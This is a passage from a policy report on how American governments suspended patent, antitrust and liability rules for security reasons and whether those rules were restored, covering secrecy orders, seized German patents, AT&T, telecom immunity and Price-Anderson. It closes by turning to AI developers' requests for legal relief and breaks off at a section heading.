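A declassified NSA history, excerpted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), records that neither the agency's research directorate nor the one responsible for protecting American communications wanted to classify the scrambler. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, said Nicolai had used spread spectrum, a way of spreading a signal across many frequencies, cleverly, and that the technique was already public. He thought it was too late to "close the door". The director, Admiral B. R. Inman, overruled them. According to the passage in Schneier on Security's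 *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), he decided to "err on the side of national security" and asked for the secrecy order.

Inman may have been concerned that a cheap scrambler could make many more conversations hard to intercept, which would be true even though the techniques were already published. But that would be an argument for controlling sales of the product, and a secrecy order on a patent application is a poor way to do that when competitors can build the same thing from public sources.

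After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew the order on Davida's device in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler in October, before any judge had ruled on either. These inventors were unusual because they had a university's support or a commercial market, and no defence contract to lose. In 1979, 200 of the 243 new secrecy orders covered applications that were already marked as classified when they reached the patent office. Those applicants mostly worked for the government or its contractors and had less reason to complain.

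The NSA then turned to persuasion. A study group of academics and the agency's general counsel recommended that researchers voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the agency when they submitted them to journals. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with everyone involved. Wallerstein doubted that the model would transfer easily, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers and published fewer than 100 papers a year. In 2026 the agency reportedly asked, but did not order, two AI companies to pause their cryptography research.

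### The orders in force today

According to the latest official figures, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force on 30 September 2024, the end of the fiscal year. That is more than the 6,149 in 1958 but fewer than the 8,293 at the end of 1944. The 2024 figure appears in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of patent office data kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that has tracked the programme for decades.

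New orders are much rarer than in wartime. From 2005 to 2015, the patent office issued about one for every 5,000 applications. The number in force grows because agencies seldom let old orders end, as a comparison with 1945 shows.

| Period | In force at the start | Lifted | Share lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to December 1945 | 8,152 | More than 7,350 | More than 90% |
| Fiscal 2017 | 5,680 | 28 | 0.5% |
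| Fiscal 2018 | 5,784 | 77 | 1.3% |
| Fiscal 2021 | 5,915 | 0 | 0% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 6,155 | 40 | 0.6% |

At the 2017 rate of rescissions, agencies would need about 200 years to lift all the secrecy orders then in force. The yearly figures in the USPTO's *Invention Secrecy Activity* add up to 1,195 new orders and 244 rescissions over the ten years to 2024, or about five new orders for each one lifted.

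The comparison is somewhat unfair to the present system. The wartime orders protected an advantage in a war that had just ended, whereas Federation of American Scientists (2016) notes that most current orders cover inventions developed with government support. An agency has no obvious reason to lift the order on a submarine component while the submarine is in service. Still, the annual renewal that Congress added in 1951 was supposed to make agencies reconsider their orders, and in 2017 they renewed more than 99% of existing ones.

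Few people ask for a secrecy order to be lifted or relaxed. The USPTO estimates in its Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025), that it will receive five petitions a year to rescind an order and 20 to modify one or permit some disclosure. The office forwards each petition to the defence agency concerned, which decides.

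The notice also describes three kinds of order. The mildest restricts exports but lets the owner use the technical information fairly widely within the country. Another applies the ordinary rules for classified material, and a general order covers everything else. The export type was the most common in 2024, accounting for 145 of the 356 new orders, so the total of 6,471 orders does not mean that as many inventions are completely hidden.

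### "John Doe" orders

Officials use the term "John Doe" order for a secrecy order imposed on a private inventor when the government has no property interest in the invention. The Federation of American Scientists counted 43 among the 85 new orders of fiscal 2018. There were 25 in 2023 and none in 2024, even though the total number of new orders nearly tripled that year. The increase therefore came entirely from inventions in which the government had a property interest.

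John Doe secrecy orders, which are imposed on private inventors, are the most doubtful legally. Unlike most government contractors, these inventors have not agreed to keep secrets as part of their work. The orders also forbid speech before it happens, which American courts call a prior restraint and seldom allow. Inventors can avoid the risk of an order by publishing without seeking a patent, but then anyone can use the invention for free.

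The Federation of American Scientists knew of no First Amendment challenge to a secrecy order in 2013. The next year Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, sued the air force over theirs. A judge allowed part of the case to continue, and in December 2015 the couple settled for $63,000, according to the federation's *Invention Secrecy*. The settlement left the constitutional question open, and the government can keep using the law without a ruling on its validity if it settles the few cases likely to test it.

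### Whether any order covers AI

No secrecy order is publicly known to cover an AI invention, but the public record is not detailed enough to rule one out. The patent office's figures divide orders by agency and type, but not by technology. Patent examiners use a list of sensitive fields that the defence agencies supply. In 2010 the government refused to release the list then in use, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Researchers have since obtained a partly redacted 2009 edition. It includes computers, as did the 1971 edition, but that category is too broad to tell which AI systems, if any, it covers.

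*Breaking Silence* (Rehan, 2026), a self-published book, says that AI patents are now coming under secrecy orders, but its website gives no example. The site also lists 6,543 orders for fiscal 2025, which would be a plausible rise of 72 from 2024. It credits the data to Steven Aftergood, who maintains the federation's table, but that table stops at 2024. The site is also unreliable on at least one point that can be checked, since it says the Damnjanovic case ended in March 2017 on undisclosed terms, which contradicts the settlement the federation lists.

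Better evidence could take a long time to appear. Outsiders normally learn what an order covered only after an agency lifts it and the patent office grants a patent. Two cryptographic inventions from the Second World War stayed secret until 2000. Lifting an order may not reveal anything, since the patent office had no record of a patent for any of the inventions released from secrecy in 2018.

The law would allow a secrecy order on an AI invention, because it covers patent applications on any subject. But if a developer keeps its training methods as trade secrets and never applies for a patent, the patent office has nothing to restrict. Secrecy orders are therefore more likely to affect a small company that needs a patent to attract investors than a large one that can rely on trade secrets.

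## Whether the suspensions helped production and invention

According to the handicap view, suspending legal limits can make a country stronger. Stronger could mean producing more weapons during a war, inventing more afterwards, or keeping technology out of enemy hands. A measure can achieve one of these and damage another. Economists have studied the effects on invention fairly closely and have some evidence on secrecy. They know much less about wartime production, although officials usually promised to increase it.

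### American invention after the seizure

Cheap access to other people's inventions could discourage companies from doing their own research, or it could help them learn. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, tested which effect was stronger after the Chemical Foundation licensed the seized German patents to American companies. They collected nearly 129,000 US organic chemistry patents granted between 1875 and 1939, which the patent office had sorted into 7,248 narrow fields. American companies had taken licences in 336 of these fields, and the rest served as the comparison group.

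American chemistry was already growing, helped by tariffs and better scientific training, so a simple count of patents before and after the seizure would be misleading. Moser and Voena used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the growth that would probably have happened without licensing. Suppose that American inventors' patents rise from 4 to 7 a year in fields with licences, and from 4 to 5 in fields without them. The method subtracts the second group's gain of 1 from the first group's gain of 3 and attributes the remaining 2 to licensing. This is correct only if both groups would have grown by the same amount without licensing.

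American inventors received about 0.15 more patents a year in a field with a licence than in one without. That is only about one extra patent per field every seven years, but the fields were small, and Moser and Voena put the overall increase at about 20%. French inventors, who could not take the licences, showed no such increase in the same fields.

The main weakness is that American companies chose what to license and might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. However, they tended to pick fields where Americans were weak. American inventors had received half of the earlier patents in those fields, against 85% across all the fields with seized patents on offer. Moser and Voena also compared fields by the number of patents on offer, which the licensees had not chosen, and still found an increase of about 9% for each patent. But German companies had decided where to patent, and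 they may have favoured promising fields.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The patent office could list one patent under several fields, so a single invention might count more than once. When Moser and Voena counted each patent only under its main field, the increase fell to 8%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect of each additional licence, however, remained statistically significant.

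The gains also came late. Companies took most of the licences between 1919 and 1922, but the largest increase in patent applications began around 1929. American chemists could not learn everything they needed from the patents. BASF, for example, had described in detail the temperatures and pressures of its process for making ammonia, but not how to prepare the catalyst. Du Pont's first batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's American machinery as well as its patents, and still could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The American authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors who knew how to run the machines.

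Companies seem to have learned mainly by making the products themselves. Du Pont's patenting rose about four times as much with each extra licence it held as with each extra licence held by another company. This evidence is only suggestive, because Du Pont may have chosen licences that suited research it already planned.

The study measures the effect of licensing, and the patents could have been licensed without being confiscated. The foundation collected nearly $700,000 in royalties, and its licensees would have learned the same chemistry if that money had gone to the German owners. The result therefore supports compulsory licensing for a fee at least as well as it supports seizing the patents.

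### The German companies that lost their patents

Pharmaceutical companies argue that compulsory licensing discourages the inventors whose patents the state licenses. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) tested this on the German side of the same episode. It divided 79,591 chemical patents, applied for in Germany between 1900 and 1930, into 212 fields. American companies had licensed at least one German-owned patent in 101 of these fields.

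| Fields | German inventors' patents a year, to 1918 | After 1918 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With American licences | 10.77 | 16.49 | +5.72 |
| Without American licences | 5.05 | 5.54 | +0.49 |

The raw difference-in-differences estimate is an increase of 5.23 patents a year. Some of this could reflect new scientific discoveries or rising demand, which would also have attracted foreign inventors to the same fields. After adjusting for foreigners' patents in Germany, Baten and colleagues estimated the increase at 2.97 patents a year, or 28% of the earlier level.

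A company that feared losing its patents might file many trivial ones to obstruct rivals, which would raise the count without adding much invention. Renewals provide a way to check for this, because German patent owners had to pay a fee each year to keep a patent, and the fee rose from 50 marks to 700. Patents kept for at least five years, which their owners presumably thought valuable, increased by 17%.

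Baten and colleagues suggest that competition explains the increase. American companies could now make the licensed products, and more German inventors entered the same fields, so the established companies had to invent to stay ahead. The increase was largest where there had been little competition.

The fields with licences were already about twice as active as the others, and patenting may have been growing slightly faster in them before 1918. Adjusting for earlier trends raised the estimated effect to up to 49%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The result also did not hold in every field, as German patenting fell in azo dyes, which had the most licensed patents.

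The German companies had lost only their American patents, and they could hope that such a war would not recur. They could still patent at home, and they soon resumed patenting in the United States. A company that expects to lose its rights every time officials cite a foreign rival might respond differently. Moser and Voena similarly suggest that the harm to inventors may be limited when licensing is a one-time response to an emergency.

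### What secrecy orders did

Gross found that the wartime secrecy orders discouraged later invention, especially by small companies.

Gross compared companies by the share of their wartime applications that the patent office had ordered secret. All had patented before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order. The estimates imply that a company with every application in a field under secrecy was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s, relative to its pre-war record, than a company with almost none. For a company with half its applications under secrecy, the reduction would be about 13 points. The effect lasted until at least 1960.

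The estimated reduction was 67 points for companies with fewer than 20 patents before the war and 22 points for larger ones, though the second estimate was imprecise enough that the true effect could have been zero. Companies with government contracts for wartime research also showed no clear reduction. A large company could more easily move its researchers to another project or protect its inventions without patents. It might even benefit if secrecy kept a smaller rival from selling a competing product.

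Companies that stopped patenting may have gone on inventing and kept the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks many of them did less research instead, because large companies are generally the most likely to switch from patents to trade secrets, and here small companies reacted most. The inference is reasonable, but patent records cannot confirm it.

Secrecy also affected inventors who had never received an order. Most orders ended together in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference to study how often later patents cited the secret ones, a rough measure of how much other inventors built on them. Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive at least one citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing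 for the same difference among other patents. The gap came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the originals. Later inventors found the older work, but a few years of follow-up research seem to be missing. The patent office did not print citations until 1947, so these data do not include any earlier follow-up.

For evidence on sales, Gross searched Du Pont's product catalogues for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. The evidence covers only one company, and customers may have been able to buy similar products under other names.

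The orders were supposed to keep technology hidden, and they seem to have done so. Gross tracked new technical words from the titles of secret patents in other patents and millions of scanned books. Before 1945, these words were no more common than new words from other patents. After the orders ended, their use rose sharply and stayed high. But censorship and ordinary classification were also in effect, so the orders may not account for all of the secrecy. The method also cannot show what enemy engineers knew.

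It is also unclear how much invention the country lost overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Others may have taken the place of inventors discouraged by an order, or these fields might have grown even faster without the orders.

### The disputed aircraft deadlock

*The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (Katznelson and Howells, 2015) rejects the usual account, in which a deadlock over the Wright patent held back aircraft production until the patent pool ended it. The paper argues that patents did not keep manufacturers out of a market in which the government was the main buyer, and that officials invented the deadlock. It also argues that the government used its position to take control of valuable patents.

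Aircraft production, patenting and investment were all rising in the years before 1917, according to *Patent Wars Sidebar*, a page of an online museum about the Wright brothers. The industry did not shrink after a judge interpreted the Wright patent broadly in 1913. This is good evidence that the patent did not stop the industry from growing, but weaker evidence that it did no harm, because manufacturers were expecting war orders and might have expanded faster without the threat of lawsuits.

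The evidence for the usual account has problems too. Bittlingmayer cites a 1933 court decision and a general's 1936 statement to Congress for the royalty demands and the threats to sue. Both came long after the events, and the manufacturers' association had itself brought the court case against the government.

Both sides of the dispute also wanted the history of the Wright patent to support a position on current patent law. *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (Howells and Katznelson, 2014) connected the usual account of the patent to the Obama administration's criticism of companies that own patents but make no products. A group representing patent owners republished the article. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) defended the usual account and said that one of Howells and Katznelson's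 main claims was inaccurate.

Bittlingmayer's economic argument holds even if production had not stopped. If an aeroplane costs $7,000 to build and a government at war would pay up to $12,000 for it, a patent owner who can block production could demand most of the $5,000 difference, even though the war did not make the invention cost more to develop. Bittlingmayer argues that the inventor would have received much less if the government had agreed a price with them in peacetime. A patent pool or a compulsory licence can bring the price closer to that peacetime price.

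The danger is greatest when a product needs patents from several owners, since each can demand a large share of the whole product's value. This may be why the aircraft pool covered wings and other structures but excluded engines and instruments. An engine's patents more often belonged to a single company, which could license them or sell the finished engine.

Bittlingmayer describes a government that held down the price of patents, as do Katznelson and Howells, but the two accounts differ on whether it had to. Bittlingmayer shows how a pool could reduce costs but does not measure whether this one increased production. Airliners became much faster and cheaper to run while the pool existed, but the jet engine was outside the agreement, and engineers abroad were also developing it.

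### Production during the wars

None of these studies shows that suspending a patent or an antitrust rule produced more weapons in time to use them. In the chemical industry, a large wartime gain is unlikely because American dye companies were slow to make use of the German inventions. They had legal permission but lacked the skill. In late 1919, they were making only about a hundred more dyes than before the war. Indigo, which had cost 20 cents a pound in 1914, still cost 40 cents in 1919.

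The case that suspension helped production is stronger for the contractors' shield of 1918, because shipyards already had the skill to do the work that a court order might have stopped. But it is hard to know how many of the reluctant manufacturers would have refused navy contracts without it. The effect on synthetic rubber is even harder to assess, because the government also paid for the factories.

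A better test would compare production at similar wartime factories, some facing a patent claim and some not, before and after the government removed the claim. If the first group then caught up, that would directly support the view that patent claims handicapped production. Without such a comparison, supporters of this view can reasonably say that removing a specific legal obstacle helps a company that is otherwise ready to produce. The evidence does not support the broader conclusion that fewer legal limits mean more production.

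Timing also matters for competition in AI, where developers measure the race in months and a benefit that takes six to nine years is of little use. Because AI companies already employ people who can train advanced models, they might benefit from new legal freedom sooner than Du Pont did, but they also have less to learn from it.

### Why safety and liability rules may differ

The gains in the patent studies came from letting more companies use inventions that already existed. Any number of companies can use the same dye process without using it up. The owner loses money and may invent less, but others can produce more and learn from the process.

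Lifting a safety rule usually doesn't give anyone access to an invention. If a government stops requiring tests before an AI model's release, the developer saves time and money while other people take on more risk. Suppose the tests cost $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected harm to other people. Dropping them would make the developer $10 million better off and the country $20 million worse off. If the tests cost more than the harm they would prevent, the country would gain from dropping them. The patent studies did not measure harm to other people, so they cannot show which case is more common.

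Relief from liability has a less direct effect. A developer can run the same tests as before, but it has less reason to prevent accidents it will not have to pay for. Relief could still help if companies were holding back useful products for fear of lawsuits over harm they could not have prevented.

Some safety rules also spread knowledge by requiring developers to publish their safety plans or report serious incidents, so that other developers can learn from their mistakes. Removing such a rule could resemble a secrecy order more than a compulsory licence. Copyright is closer to patents, because a developer that trains on a book uses something that already exists. But authors may not be able to respond to new competition as German chemical companies did.

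Researchers could study AI safety laws with the same difference-in-differences method. California's and New York's laws apply only to the largest developers, so they could compare those companies with slightly smaller ones before and after the laws took effect. They would need to count serious incidents and harm to users as well as delayed releases and lost research. They would also need to know whether better funding for the regulator could have prevented the delay while keeping the rule in place.

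The effects of these laws would be difficult to study. The laws cover only a few large companies, which differ from smaller ones in many other ways. Developers often release the same model everywhere, so one state's law can change what users get in another. The worst accidents may also be so rare that several years of data would contain none, so the data would not show even a large reduction in risk. Near misses, independent tests of models and the price of liability insurance could provide evidence sooner.

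## Whether suspended limits were restored

A suspension that helps production can still do lasting damage if the legal limit is never restored. Of nine American measures from the two world wars, five ended with the ordinary rule back in force, one was partly reversed, and three became permanent. Often, either the limit was restored or compensation was paid, but not both.

| Measure | Start | End | What ended it | Compensation |
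|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft patent pool | 1917 | 1975 | Antitrust suit and consent decree | $2 million each for the Wright and Curtiss companies |
| Secrecy orders under the 1917 act | 1917 | End of the war | The act's own terms | Only if the government used the invention |
| Seizure of German patents | 1918 | Partial return from 1928 | Act of Congress, after many patents had expired or changed hands | Partial |
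| Contractors' shield (now Section 1498) | 1918 | Still in force | Nothing | Yes, from public funds |
| Secrecy orders of the Second World War | 1940 | November 1945 for most | A deadline agreed by officials | Mainly for inventions the government used |
| The power to issue secrecy orders | 1940 | Still in force | Nothing; permanent since 1952 | A right to claim, with few successes |
| Second seizure of enemy patents | 1942 | Never returned | The patents expired | None for German and Japanese owners |
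| Deferral of antitrust cases | 1942 | After the war | The end of the war | None for the delay |
| Antitrust immunity certificates | 1942 | 1947, plus up to six months | Repeal by Congress | None for conduct the certificates covered |

Most of the limits that were restored were ones officials had only paused. A prosecutor who postpones a case can still pursue it, and an inventor under a secrecy order still has the application, so ending the pause takes nothing from anyone else. Patents that the government had sold were much harder to return. The contractors' shield lasted because Congress had written it into permanent law, so nobody had to act to keep it.

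Compensation was available mostly where the limits were not restored. Patent owners never regained the power to stop a government contractor from using their inventions, but they can collect compensation. The antitrust laws applied in full again after 1947, but a customer who had been overcharged under an immunity certificate still could not collect anything.

Eight of the nine measures began during a world war, and the other, the 1940 secrecy law, began shortly before the United States entered World War II. Three later cases arose when Congress had not declared war.

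### AT&T and the Defense Department

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, the company that ran most of the American telephone system, for monopolising telephone equipment. The department asked the court to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made the equipment, and to require AT&T to license its patents.

According to *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene, 1982), the president of AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett in February 1952, during the Korean War, to help get the antitrust case against AT&T suspended until the war was over. AT&T's lawyers told the attorney general the same day that preparing for trial was taking important staff away from defence projects. On 20 March, Lovett asked for an indefinite postponement, although nobody in his department had independently checked whether a trial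 would interfere with defence work. Harold Greene, the judge who approved AT&T's break-up, drew this account from a 1959 House investigation.

The attorney general refused to postpone the case. Under the 1942 plan, a letter from a military secretary would have postponed it unless the president intervened. By 1952 the Justice Department again had the power to decide, so the Defense Department had to persuade it.

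It had more success after Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953. AT&T's general counsel wrote in a memorandum that the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, told him that June that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case." The next month Lovett's successor, Charles Wilson, wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric would break up an organisation on which critical defence projects depended. Wilson's letter repeated, almost word for word, what AT&T had written when the Defense Department asked it to explain why the department should want the case to end.

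The consent decree of January 1956 let AT&T keep Western Electric. It barred AT&T from businesses other than regulated communications and required it to license its patents to anyone who paid an appropriate royalty, but the Justice Department gave up every structural change it had asked for. A judge approved the decree after a hearing whose transcript is six pages long. The settlement also spared AT&T the triple damages that competitors might have claimed if it had lost in court, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history of the industry.

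The security claim was probably not the only reason for the mild decree. Brownell seems to have already wanted to settle when Wilson's letter arrived. AT&T also lobbied each member of the Federal Communications Commission, which then told the Justice Department that separating Western Electric was not essential.

In November 1974 the U.S. Department of Justice announced a second suit against AT&T, which it called the world's largest privately owned corporation. It later explained that the 1956 decree had not done enough to protect competition. The Defense Department objected again. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), a study by an army colonel, follows the dispute between the two departments. In February 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote that much of the military's ability to control its strategic weapons depended on AT&T's network. In April his deputy asked the Justice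 Department to drop the case.

William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, told reporters that he did not intend to "fold up my tent and go away". He was the senior official in charge of the AT&T case because both of his superiors had withdrawn over past ties to the company. He promised to take the military's concerns into account in any break-up.

The Defense Department then produced a study predicting that a break-up would have a "lethal long-term effect" on the country's ability to rely on the network, and AT&T submitted it as evidence. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.* (1981), Judge Greene of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts, and that nobody at the agency responsible seemed able to check them. He admitted the study because the department had sincerely held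 the same opinion for decades, but gave it less weight than he would have given an independent one.

In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies. History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement* attributes the decision to bills in Congress that might have treated the company more harshly. The Defense Department reluctantly accepted the agreement in April. The decree required the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, and Greene said he would review whether this contact point had enough money and authority. The break-up took effect on 1 January 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service (1984).

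The security concern had helped prevent a break-up in 1956, but this time it became one of the decree's terms. That is much closer to what Floyd's conditions require, since a contact point for emergencies burdens competitors far less than an exemption from antitrust law. It is harder to say whether the contact point was an adequate substitute for a single network. Writing before the break-up took effect, Bolling expected it to make military communications harder to manage, but thought that competition might also bring better technology.

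The break-up of AT&T restored the suspended limits only in a loose sense. The 1949 suit had sought to separate Western Electric from AT&T, but under the 1982 decree AT&T kept Western Electric and was freed from the restrictions in the 1956 decree. The Justice Department was again willing to break up a monopoly over the military's objection, but only after 26 years. Neither decree compensated AT&T's competitors for the years between 1956 and 1982.

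### Immunity for the telephone companies

In December 2005 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had been eavesdropping without warrants since the September 2001 attacks, with help from telephone companies. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits, alleging that the companies had given the agency access to nearly all communications passing through their American facilities. The government acknowledged a programme aimed at international communications with al-Qaeda but denied the wider surveillance alleged in the lawsuits.

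In 2008 Congress passed Section 802, which gave the companies retroactive immunity. A federal appeals court explained in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2011), published by FindLaw, that a judge must dismiss a case if the attorney general certifies either that the company did not help or that it helped under one of several kinds of authority. One kind covers counterterrorism activities that the president authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, if officials had told the company in writing that the activity was lawful. The judge can refuse to dismiss the case only if the certification lacks substantial evidence.

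If the attorney general says that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reads the evidence in private and cannot reveal which ground applied. A customer could therefore lose the case without learning whether the company had taken part.

The Senate Intelligence Committee defended the immunity by arguing that companies facing long lawsuits might refuse lawful requests in future. The navy had made a similar argument about its contractors in 1918. But Congress gave patent owners a claim for money against the government to replace the one it took away, while telephone customers kept only the claims they already had against the government.

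A district judge dismissed the suits in 2009, and the appeals court upheld the immunity in 33 of them in December 2011, reasoning partly that customers could still challenge the surveillance by suing the government. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in 2012, according to Go Syfert's page on *In Re Nat'l SEC. Agency Telecomm* (2011). Another group of customers argued that Congress had taken their right to sue without compensation, as Justia's *McMurray, et al. v. Verizon Communications Inc., et al* (2011) explains. That claim failed because the court lacked jurisdiction, according to FindLaw's *In re* (2011).

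The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency* describes the main suit that remained. AT&T customers sued the government in September 2008. A judge dismissed the case in 2010, and the appeals court revived it in 2011. The customers lost again in 2019, when the judge found that they could not prove with admissible evidence that the agency had monitored their own communications, and that the classified evidence was too dangerous to disclose. The appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2022.

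After nearly 14 years, the customers had received no money and no final decision on whether the surveillance was legal. The appeals court had ruled that a court could hear their claims against the government, not that they would win. The right to sue was of little use to them because they could not obtain the evidence.

The immunity for programmes authorised by the president covered a fixed period ending in January 2007, and Congress did not repeal the surveillance laws. Customers permanently lost their claims against the companies for that period, but a company that later helped with surveillance without a court order or another recognised form of authority could still be sued.

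### The cap on nuclear liability

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to guarantee some money for victims of a nuclear accident and to persuade private companies to build reactors. The companies feared that a large accident would bankrupt them, and no insurer would cover all the risk. The argument for relief was about developing an industry rather than defeating an enemy, so the case is better evidence about how long temporary relief lasts than about security claims.

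The act capped the industry's liability for one accident at $560 million. Private insurance would pay the first $60 million and the government the next $500 million. Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* notes that the original term was ten years. Congress has since extended it to 1977, 1987, 2002, 2004, 2025 and now 2065, which would bring the total to 108 years.

People living near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building challenged the cap. A federal judge ruled in their favour in 1977, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision the next year, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) reports.

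The expiry dates have also had less effect than they appear to, because an expiry only stops the government from covering new reactors. Existing reactors keep their protection for as long as they operate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress has missed some of the dates, including the one in August 1987, which it extended a year later. Such a lapse puts pressure on companies that want to build reactors, but does not give people living near existing ones a right to full damages.

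The renewals did change who would pay. A draft of a 2021 report to Congress by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, describes the main changes. In 1966 Congress made it easier for victims of a severe accident to claim compensation without proving fault. In 1975 it required each large reactor's owner to contribute up to $5 million if an accident anywhere in the country exhausted the private insurance.

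The effect of the 1975 change depended on the number of reactors. When the commission licensed the eightieth large reactor in November 1982, the owners' contributions came to $400 million. These contributions and $160 million of private insurance covered the full $560 million cap, so the government no longer owed anything for an ordinary accident at a large reactor. After that, the cap rose as the industry grew.

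However, the cap stayed at $560 million until 1982 while prices rose. In 2019 dollars, it fell from about $5 billion in 1957 to $1.48 billion in 1982, a loss of roughly 70%. By early 2025, the cap had risen to about $16.3 billion. Private insurance would cover $500 million of that, and reactor operators would pay the rest, up to $165.9 million for each of 95 reactors.

No American accident has come close to the cap. The largest set of claims, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, totaled about $71 million in current dollars. But the Congressional Research Service cites reports that damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, exceeded $90 billion. The cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest.

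Supporters of the liability cap make the serious argument that victims might get less money, or get it later, under ordinary liability law, because a bankrupt operator pays very little. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, since operators do not have to insure against the worst accidents. Much of the evidence that the industry still needs the cap comes from companies with an obvious interest in limiting their liability. They told Congress in 1957 and at later renewals that they probably would not take part without some limit, and they may have been right.

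### What accompanied restoration

A recognised end to the emergency mattered most when officials had tied a measure to it. Japan's surrender led officials to set the deadline for secrecy orders, and the immunity certificates' expiry date depended on the end of the war. Peace had little effect on other measures. The aircraft pool lasted 57 years after the First World War, and the contractors' shield remains in force. A limit could also be restored before the emergency ended. AT&T was broken up during the Cold War, while the Reagan administration was planning to spend about $18 billion on its most important military communications.

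Restoration also needed someone responsible for it. In 1945 Casper Ooms, the Commissioner of Patents, pressed the agencies to release secret inventions, and in 1981 Baxter took personal charge of the AT&T case. But officials who must review a measure do not always end it. Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report on whether the liability cap should continue, and the commission's draft recommended keeping it with modest changes. Defence agencies must reconsider secrecy orders every year, and they renew nearly all of them. In 1945, by contrast, the orders ended unless an agency asked to keep them, and that rule may have mattered more than having an official in charge.

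Preserving old legal claims makes it possible to restore a limit but does not guarantee it. In 1942 Congress suspended the time limit for prosecuting antitrust violations, which let prosecutors bring cases after the war that would otherwise have expired. In 2008 it left telephone customers' claims against the government in place, but they failed because of secrecy. An old claim is not always needed. The 1956 decree had settled the first suit against AT&T, but the Justice Department could bring another by alleging that the company was still monopolising its markets.

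Lawsuits by people harmed by the suspensions have done less to restore limits than one might expect. German patent owners, neighbours of nuclear plants and telephone customers all sued, and the courts eventually ruled against them. The release of thousands of inventions in 1945 did not depend on a lawsuit. Suing has worked better for getting money, as it did for some inventors under secrecy orders.

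The AT&T case is the best evidence that an agency with an opposing mission can help. The Antitrust Division's job was to challenge monopolies, so it had a reason to resist when the Defense Department asked it to stop. Yet the Justice Department had the same mission both when it refused Lovett in 1952 and when it accepted the mild decree in 1956. In the surveillance cases, its head signed the certifications that ended the customers' suits. An opposing mission seems to help only when the official in charge is willing and free to act on it, as Baxter was after his superiors withdrew from the case.

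Twelve cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. Several of the conditions were present together in 1945, and many of the wartime measures began and ended with the same war, so they are not independent. The classifications also involve judgement. Someone who thinks the aircraft pool was lawful from the start would not count its end as a restoration, and someone who looks only at Western Electric would say the AT&T remedy was never imposed.

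The cases are also unusually well documented, which could bias the result either way. Historians and lawyers are more likely to notice a liability cap that lasts for decades than a small exemption that expires. But a prosecutor who drops an investigation for security reasons may leave no public record, so some of the most complete failures to restore a limit could be missing. All of the cases are American. Countries without strong private antitrust suits, independent courts or legislative investigations might restore limits less often or use different methods.

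### Rivalry without a surrender

The Cold War is the closest precedent for a rivalry with no agreed end, and it supports the worry that exceptions persist in such conditions. President Truman's Korean War emergency prolonged secrecy orders for decades, until Congress ended the emergency by statute while the Soviet Union was still a rival. In the AT&T case, officials accepted a security argument in 1956. Overcoming the same argument in 1982 took a new suit and an unusually determined prosecutor.

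A long rivalry therefore lacks the event that prompted the release of 1945, but a legislature can create a substitute, most obviously a fixed expiry date. Price-Anderson shows the weakness of such dates. Companies that depend on an exception have every reason to ask for an extension, and lawmakers may find it safer to agree than to risk blame for ending it. The dates were still useful because Congress used the renewals to demand more from the industry.

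A law can also end a special arrangement when a measurable condition is met. The government's obligation to pay for accidents at large reactors ended in 1982 because the industry had grown enough to cover the amount itself. Nobody had to declare an emergency over, and Congress did not have to vote again. But the change relieved only taxpayers, and the operators' liability remained capped.

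## AI companies' claims for relief from copyright and antitrust law

In September 2026, American courts and officials were considering two kinds of legal relief for AI developers. The Justice Department asked a court to rule that developers may train models on copyrighted text without permission. Other parts of the same administration opposed an antitrust exemption that would let rival developers agree to slow down.

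### The government's statement in the OpenAI cases

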